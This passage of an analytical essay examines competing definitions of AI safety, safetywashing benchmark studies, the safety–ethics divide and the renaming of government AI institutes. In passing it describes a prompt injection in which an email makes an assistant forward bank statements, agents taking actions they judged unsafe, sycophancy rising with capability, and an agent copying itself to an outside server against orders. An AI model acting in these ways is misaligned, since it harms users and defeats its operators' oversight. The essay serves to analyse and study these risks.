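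The review shows that a lot of respectable research fits the broad sense. It can't show that this is what people mean by "AI safety", because the search terms determined much of what it found. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so a search for it will find many papers on classifying noisy data. The review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who use the narrow sense publish much of their work, and included preprints only through the citation search. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps, and that their search captured the field at only one point in time. The search predates most of the research on today's AI agents.

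### Too broad or too narrow

The usual complaint about the broad sense is that it dilutes the term. If everything bad is a safety problem, calling something a safety problem gives no guidance on what to do about it. Fearnley and Habli recount that after the first global AI safety summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the broad usage to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries.

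Defenders of a broad definition can answer that a broad field may have precisely defined parts, as medicine has cardiology. This is true in principle, but AI researchers often don't define the parts. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used a broad definition to collect 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Only 34% came with an explicit account of their blind spots, and only 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard.

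Another complaint is that a broad definition of AI safety brings in politics under a technical label. Almost everyone agrees that a bioweapon is harmful, but people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair, so calling bias a safety problem may give one side's view of fairness the authority of engineering. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) include a version of this complaint, headed "Political Trojan Horse", in a list of arguments they consider dubious.

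One reply is that narrow definitions are political too. Deciding that only catastrophes count also determines whose problems get money and attention, and even an engineer's notion of acceptable risk involves a value judgment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer a subtler reply in a footnote. They say safety researchers generally assume that some outcome is harmful and measurable, and study how to prevent it. Work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. So a project to stop a tool from rejecting qualified women would count, but a dispute over the right definition of fairness might not. This distinction helps, but someone still has to decide that the outcome is harmful before the safety researchers start, and the political disagreement will move to that decision.

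One objection to the narrow sense is that its boundary is arbitrary. Many of the catastrophes that worry researchers are larger versions of familiar harms. For example, AI-generated propaganda that misleads some voters is a social harm, and enough of it might permanently disempower a population. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this counts against having a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called.

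The boundary between research on existential risk and research on smaller harms is vague, but it isn't arbitrary. An existential catastrophe is by definition permanent, so nobody can fix the problem after the first one, the way engineers do after a plane crash. This is a reason for some people to work full time on preventing one, even if they borrow most of their methods from that other research. But it doesn't justify reserving the word "safety" for their work.

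### Sorting the five cases

The table applies four definitions to research on each of the five harms. One of them comes from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which followed a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. This definition covers technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks.

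| Harm to prevent | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Safety-science baseline | Technical work on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Yes | No | No, since nobody suffers injury or damage | No, if the tool only screens applicants |
| Self-driving car crash | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Help with a bioweapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companion chatbot harming a teenager | Yes | No | Only if the harm is severe | Yes, if a general-purpose model runs it |
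| System that escapes control | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it could injure people or damage property | Yes |

The Engineering Conception isn't in the table because it sorts projects by method. Under that conception, a hazard analysis of the hiring tool would count as AI safety research, but a philosophical paper on why a system might escape control would not.

The most surprising disagreement between professional communities is over self-driving cars. For an engineer, they are the clearest example of AI safety, since a standard for the safety of automotive electronics existed long before ChatGPT. According to Fearnley and Habli, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, listed self-driving car crashes alongside discriminatory hiring algorithms as accidental harms in 2023. Yet the Singapore document expressly excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems.

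Help with a bioweapon looks easy, but a definition based on accidents, like the one in *Concrete Problems*, would exclude it.

The teenager's case depends on how bad the harm is and what the product was supposed to do. Suppose a company designs a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and it meets that specification while a depressed user withdraws from everyone else. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects that AI developers tend to treat a system as safe if it does what it was intended to do. Safety engineers distinguish requirements for what a system should do from requirements for what it must not cause, and a system can meet all the requirements of the first kind and still be dangerous.

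Yu and colleagues tried to estimate how often a related problem affects American teenagers who use general chatbots. They scored the models' replies to mental-health scenarios and combined the scores with estimates of how many teenagers seek such advice and how often. They estimate that about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month about non-suicidal self-injury get a reply with too little empathy or understanding. This is a rough estimate of exposure to poor replies, not of how many teenagers those replies harmed. The AI grader gave the same score as a human expert on 77% of the 30 answers they checked. Still, if the true number is anywhere near 100,000, it would be hard to justify to a parent the claim that this subject isn't safety.

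### Aim or effect

The Safety Conception classifies research by its aim, but researchers can easily claim an aim that is hard for others to check. The developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback could sincerely call it safety work, and a critic could reasonably reply that its largest effect was commercial.

Ren and colleagues would define AI safety research by goals on which researchers can measure progress separately from general improvements in capability. This definition gives much more weight to the effect of the research. But effect alone would be a strange test of whether work belongs to the field, since people often don't learn the effect until years later. A failed attempt to detect deception in a model is still safety research, just as a failed drug trial is still medical research.

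It seems better to classify a project by its aim and to judge by its effect whether it deserves credit as progress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safe Scenario is much like this, since a project counts as safety research because of its aim and gets priority according to how much it is expected to reduce harm. In practice, though, the label "safety" brings credit by itself, which gives people a reason to use it for work that mainly makes AI more capable.

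### Safetywashing and its measurement

Safetywashing is presenting work that mainly makes AI more capable as work that makes it safer. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it comes about, and not all of them require dishonesty. People assume that research is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators report capability gains as safety gains. And researchers describe their work in terms of safety because a funder wants to pay for safety. (Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term a little differently, for companies that talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.)

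The charge came partly from inside the field. Many of the study's authors, including its two leads, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns about extinction risk. They wanted to know whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything that capability benchmarks didn't.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medical questions, common sense and other subjects. They put these in a table, B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then computed the table's first principal component, PC₁. This is a list of weights, one for each benchmark, chosen so that the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

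Capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. The listed models' scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mistral's large Mixtral model.

Finally, they used Spearman's correlation to check whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A value of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average.

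| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on overseeing advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer (used as a test of alignment) | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
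| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so a company could raise its scores on those just by training a bigger model. The negative correlations are at least as important, because they mean that more capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

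Scores on most of the bias benchmarks they examined did not correlate with capability, while scores on the alignment benchmarks did. So by this measure, bias research, which the Catastrophic Conception excludes, was more distinct from ordinary AI development than some of the research it includes.

The study also shows that the correlation between calibration and accuracy can depend heavily on how calibration is measured. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy correlated at 20.1%.

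A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. The correlation suggests only that the improvement would have happened without special effort, so safety researchers might do more good elsewhere, as Ren and colleagues recommend. A correlation across different models also can't show whether a particular technique makes a given model safer. To test that, researchers would have to apply the technique and keep the rest of the model the same.

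Ren and colleagues called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their data don't support that claim, because MT-Bench and the other alignment test they used measure which answers people like, not whether a model is trying to do what its operator wants. A theorist who cares about what the model is trying to do could accept all the reported scores and ask for better tests.

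### What later studies found

Most of those 26 models are now obsolete, but later studies have used newer ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 that gave usable rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for detecting unsafe content or for bias often agreed only weakly with others of the same kind. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

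One widely used bias test, BBQ, illustrates the problem. It is often the only bias test whose results companies report for a new model. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may be bad at reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This correlation qualifies Ren and colleagues' fairly positive findings about bias tests, although they too had warned about part of BBQ and complained that Google DeepMind was presenting it as a safety result.

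Safety also doesn't seem to be a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that one underlying factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The three factors were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of requests that are harmful only in context. Some desirable properties also conflict. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

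For AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions, the choice of test can reverse the safety ranking of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B came first at not carrying out harmful tasks and last at recognizing harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless. The link with capability depended on the metric, as it had for calibration. On a benchmark in which models judge such records, a measure of balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly correlated at only 0.16. On the same benchmark's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that produced valid results.

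Benchmarks that disagree in this way can still each be valid, since resisting a hacker and refusing to help a criminal are different skills. But a company's claim to have built a "safer" model is nearly meaningless until the company names the harm and the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks of agents' behavior and found that they cover a broad range of risks but that their methods are still immature. In several of them, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. Several also offered early evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

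## Whether AI safety and AI ethics are separate fields

Under the Safety Conception, research on biased hiring tools is AI safety research. But most people who do that research call it AI ethics.

### What the two names came to stand for

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems people were already using, while safety researchers, in the narrow sense, worry more about systems that don't exist yet. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The next year, another team found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. The two main AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), both date from 2018.

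Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety and ethics researchers as diagnosing problems differently. If a hiring tool rejects women, a safety researcher tends to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask why the company's past hiring favored men and who benefits from automating it.

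Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the names "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Longtermism and effective altruism are themselves positions in moral philosophy, so "ethics" doesn't distinguish one group from the other. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it is used on. They also object to "near-term" and "long-term", since discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and AI that people can't control may do serious harm within a decade.

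### The pause letter and the reply

The quarrel was several years old when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, brought it to a wide audience. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. It asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization, but also whether machines should spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs. It called for new regulators, audits, liability for harm, watermarks to identify synthetic media and public money for technical safety research.

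The first work in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell that had led to Gebru's dispute with Google. On March 31, the four published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), accusing the signatories of fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and blaming longtermism for this. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their systems produce. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms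 "a privilege that some of us don't have."

The letter addressed some of these harms, so the claim that it addressed none is too strong. It mentioned propaganda and proposed watermarks, a remedy for synthetic media that the reply endorsed. But it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. Both sides wanted binding regulation, and neither wanted technology executives to make the decisions.

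They disagreed more deeply about the effects of talking about powerful AI. According to the reply, such talk exaggerated the software's abilities, led people to trust its output, and shifted responsibility from companies to machines. The reply's dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary has aged badly, but its point about responsibility doesn't depend on that dismissal, since a company can be just as answerable for a very capable system as for a poor one.

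The argument soon spread. *Big bang, low bar*, a defense of taking existential risk seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that June urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Some prominent people on the other side ranked existential risk above present harms. *Whose Safety?* quotes Hinton telling *Rolling Stone* that the replacement of humans as the apex intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and Tegmark saying that other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct.

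### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups of researchers are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the largest in machine learning and language processing as well as FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". On a test set, this filter caught 91% of known safety papers and 80% of known ethics papers, but it also let through many irrelevant ones. So they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts and discard papers that weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

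Roytburg and Miller classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% of papers as mixed. They gave each author one of the same labels by combining the scores of all that author's papers. For the network analysis, they excluded anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

The main measure, homophily, is the share of pairs from the same group among all pairs of these people who wrote a paper together. It was 83.1%, whereas two equally large groups that mixed freely would score about 50%.

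Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right under their own definitions, by which a pure safety author has no ethics keywords in any of these papers and a pure ethics author has no safety keywords. Two such authors can't have written a paper together, so counting only pure authors would give 100%. The published figures for safety authors (73.5%), ethics authors (68.2%) and the whole network are consistent with each other if every author was put in one of two groups. Authors who had written about both subjects, who made up 51% of the repeat authors, must therefore have been put in one or the other.

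That 51% suggests much more crossover than the headline figure does, but it is also uncertain. "AI transparency" was on the safety list and "transparency" was on the ethics list, so a single abstract about explaining a model's decisions could match both. One stray keyword was enough to classify an author as mixed, and people who write many papers have more chances to use one.

Homophily is also hard to interpret here because authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers. Writing a safety paper together shifts both authors' labels toward safety, so almost any two topics would look separate on this measure. Roytburg and Miller showed that the separation was greater than in randomized networks, but a comparison with the separation between two other neighboring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics, would have been more informative.

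Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the bridging connections. A bridging connection is a shortest chain of co-authors between someone in safety and someone in ethics. Their detailed results are for authors rather than papers, and show that 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because researchers with many co-authors connect people throughout the network, whatever their field. The concentration is therefore very weak evidence that the links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

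There is better evidence of a modest gap. A researcher could reach 16.9% of the researchers on the other side within five steps along the lines, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. Yet two ethics researchers were even less likely to be within five steps of each other (15.0%).

### What the two literatures contain

The results also depend on how safety is defined. For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers with their own collection, which they had sorted using the narrow definition from AI companies' safety frameworks. They agreed with Roytburg and Miller's label for 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. They considered most of the other safety papers to be about the reliability of ordinary models or about machine learning in general.

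Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers mainly by source. They counted all 1,770 papers in the AIES and FAccT proceedings as ethics, and took 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review, safety labs and individual researchers. Ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers focused more on anticipating risks from new capabilities. Both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. This method can identify problems the fields share, but it can't measure how often researchers work across them, because a paper about deceptive AI counts as ethics if it appears at FAccT.

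Silva and Oduro's November 2026 study covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They used language models to screen every title and abstract, then to code the candidates in detail. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers overtook them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. Machine-learning and language conferences accounted for 97% of the safety papers, but also for about two-thirds of the ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in six years.

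The contents differ sharply:

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Use automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Draw on data from participants | 1% | 10% |
| Mention social harm | 11% | 78% |

Silva and Oduro argue that this leaves anti-Blackness, which they regard as catastrophic, outside the field whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophes. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three describe racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others are about harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

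Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, because they generally assigned social bias in language models to ethics. They therefore also counted vocabulary, which doesn't depend on how they classified each paper. The 11% figure also depends on their coding rules, which did not count catastrophic risk alone as social harm, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could score "no".

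They also found that only 28 safety papers were about biological risk, scheming, dangerous capabilities or controlling untrusted AI. That is surprisingly few, given that critics accuse safety researchers of thinking about little else. The number is low partly because the sample leaves out preprints, workshop papers and company reports. Some researchers may also study interpretability because they fear an AI takeover, without saying so in their abstracts.

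### The distraction argument

The most common complaint from the ethics side is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is causing now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspapers and blogs. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) Their version goes like this:

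1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate on legislation about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

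For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They argue that executives are prominent in the debate because they are rich and powerful, and that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down.

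Their reply about companies is weaker. They point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased outputs from the Gemini image generator unacceptable. But a company can apologize for an embarrassing product and still prefer that legislators focus on risks that might arise in the 2040s.

Their evidence on legislation is partly out of date. They cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But in 2025, California and New York both enacted laws on the most advanced models. *Whose Safety?* treats these laws as signs that political attention has moved toward catastrophic risk. They would support the distraction argument only if legislators would otherwise have done more about discrimination or surveillance, and nobody has shown that.

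Premise 2 assumes that the concerns compete. Sometimes they must, for instance when a government institute with twenty researchers has to choose which tests they run. But some measures, such as audits and liability, can help with both. The concerns can also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that the social and political damage from today's AI could make other existential risks worse. The pause letter also cited this paper.

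### Testing it on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested one form of the argument in three online survey experiments. These were run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. The other participants each saw five, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

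If extinction talk distracts people, those who read about it should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Mostly they didn't:

| Effect of the existential-risk headlines | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
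| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance levels are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested. Only the drop of 0.42 in May looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051) and didn't reappear in June with a larger sample. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

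This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. People rating risks also don't have to choose between them, since they can give every risk a nine, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislator has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

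Critics usually have those kinds of distraction in mind. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, claims that money and policy attention are going to the governance of systems that don't exist, while the public learns to accept present harms in exchange for avoiding an apocalypse. Testing this would require some idea of where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. Philanthropic money may not have gone to AI ethics. If Coefficient Giving stopped worrying about AI takeover, it would probably move more of that money to malaria and farm animal welfare than to algorithmic fairness.

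The steady share of ethics papers in *Whose Safety?* is mild evidence that safety research has not crowded out ethics research, though ethics might have grown faster without the competition. In policy, talk of extinction could even speed up action on current AI. *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, speculates that this happened in one case. The pause letter possibly sped up the European Union's AI Act, because members of the European Parliament who doubted the talk of extinction wrote a letter of their own.

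### The complaint in the other direction

Some safety researchers complain that ethics work is too diffuse to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. An engineer who hears that a model should be "just" or "inclusive" may not know what to change in the code, and a critique of a whole society is hard to turn into a training procedure.

The complaint that AI ethics is too vague for engineers to act on is true of some research, but much of the field is specific. In Silva and Oduro's collection, 42% of ethics papers are about fairness and discrimination and another 23% are about privacy and surveillance, and researchers have precise mathematical definitions for parts of both subjects. The complaint also assumes that engineers are the ones who have to act, but a legislature can require companies to disclose their training data, as DAIR demands. Safety researchers are in a weak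 position to complain about vagueness while they disagree over whose values an aligned AI should follow.

Bristow and colleagues list other grievances from the safety side, alongside those of the ethics side. One is that critics dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI with names such as "criti-hype" (criticism that feeds a technology's exaggerated claims) or "spicy autocorrect", instead of arguing that it won't happen. The safety side says that if it does happen, fixing only today's harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

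### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to divide people into a safety camp and an ethics camp. They accept that there are real differences: people on the safety side generally think uncontrollable AI is much more likely, and tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while people on the ethics side tend to give priority to those who are already worst off. But opinions also vary on whether to release models openly, whether AI companies have too much power, how far anyone can steer the technology, and whether today's models are a real advance. Someone's view on one of these doesn't reliably predict their view on the others. For example, a person can think extinction is a serious possibility and also think that companies exploit the fear of it.

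It is reasonable to call AI safety and AI ethics separate fields, since their conferences, methods and much of their subject matter differ. But knowing which field a researcher works in is a poor way to predict what they believe or which policies they would support.

Bristow and colleagues recommend joint work on particular policies and say people should speak up when they agree with the other side. They note that some researchers reject the idea of bridging the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor working on shared problems and warn against a polite arrangement in which one group works on fairness, the other works on alignment, and neither considers how the two interact. Some groups have cooperated on shared problems. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, jointly asked for three US policies to address both present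 harms and future threats.

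## Governments rename AI safety

Britain and the United States each opened an institute with "AI safety" in its name in November 2023. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop calling the technology "artificial intelligence". In these cases, governments sometimes changed only the name and sometimes only the policy.

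### Safety and security in engineering

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by whether someone means to do harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, where a system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If Bob repeats the calculation and gets a different number, he knows something went wrong. But this doesn't protect them from Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice has to use a key that only she and Bob know.

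The distinction between safety and security is useful because the remedies differ. Testing a self-driving car in heavy rain doesn't keep hackers out of its brakes. But many cases involve both. If a hacker gets into the brakes and the car crashes, a security breach has caused a safety failure.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's bank statements. Lin and colleagues call this a security problem because the attacker intends the harm. But the attack works because the assistant can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, which is a flaw in how the model behaves. Lin and colleagues accept that an overly trusting model has a safety weakness that attackers can exploit.

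Someone who asks a model for help with a bioweapon intends harm but may not need to attack the model, because a model without safeguards does what the user asks. Lin and colleagues' formal definition of AI security doesn't cover this case, although they list deliberate misuse under security elsewhere. This is a problem of national security, which means protecting the country from people who use the model rather than protecting the model. Governments mostly mean this kind of security.

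An agent that acts against its operator is a safety problem whose remedies come largely from security. Lin and colleagues put misaligned goals under safety, along with existential risk, because no person intended the harm. The adversaries they list are hackers, criminals, hostile states and malicious insiders. But an agent that copied itself to an outside server against orders would behave much like a malicious insider, and its operator would want the same defenses, such as restricted access and constant monitoring.

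Many languages use one word for both safety and security, such as Chinese *anquan*, German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. Speakers can add a qualifier to distinguish the two, but a plain Chinese translation of the British institute's name could be the same before and after its February 2025 renaming.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British name change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's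 science laboratory. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics saw the change as a narrowing of the institute's remit. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts the new remit with the 2023 one, which included social harms. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* makes a similar point about misinformation and AI's effects on society. Hogarth's remark is compatible with this criticism if the institute had never done much work on these topics, in which case the government mainly withdrew a promise to do it.

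The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about the military. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the group took the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward using frontier AI (the most advanced models) in defense and national security. The government described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier AI, which isn't the same as deploying it. Still, an institute that works closely with the defense ministry may find it awkward to criticize the ministry's systems.

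The institute's remit still included loss of control, the risk that AI escapes human control. In a written statement ten days after the announcement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. So the institute gave up bias but kept loss of control, though engineers would class both as safety. Its new name fits the government's sense of "security" much better than the engineers' sense.

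The institute seems well resourced. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, by mid-2026 it had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had found in their newest models, and none found by CAISI. Its ties to the security services also grew in September 2025, when a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The British renaming therefore came with a real but fairly modest change of policy.

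### The American center

Washington's official explanation was more combative. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

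Two early readings of the renaming were nearly opposite. Carvao (2025) described a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

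MacKenzie was more accurate about the center's daily work. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it kept testing frontier models as it had under President Biden. Carvao was right that the priorities had changed, since resisting foreign regulation is an unusual task for a safety institute. The examples of demonstrable risks also omitted loss of control, although the words "such as" meant the list was not exhaustive.

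The center's more serious losses came about a year after its June 2025 renaming, while its name stayed the same. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center's funding for the year was about $15 million. It had little influence when officials put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, though it seems to have tested the technology days before. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

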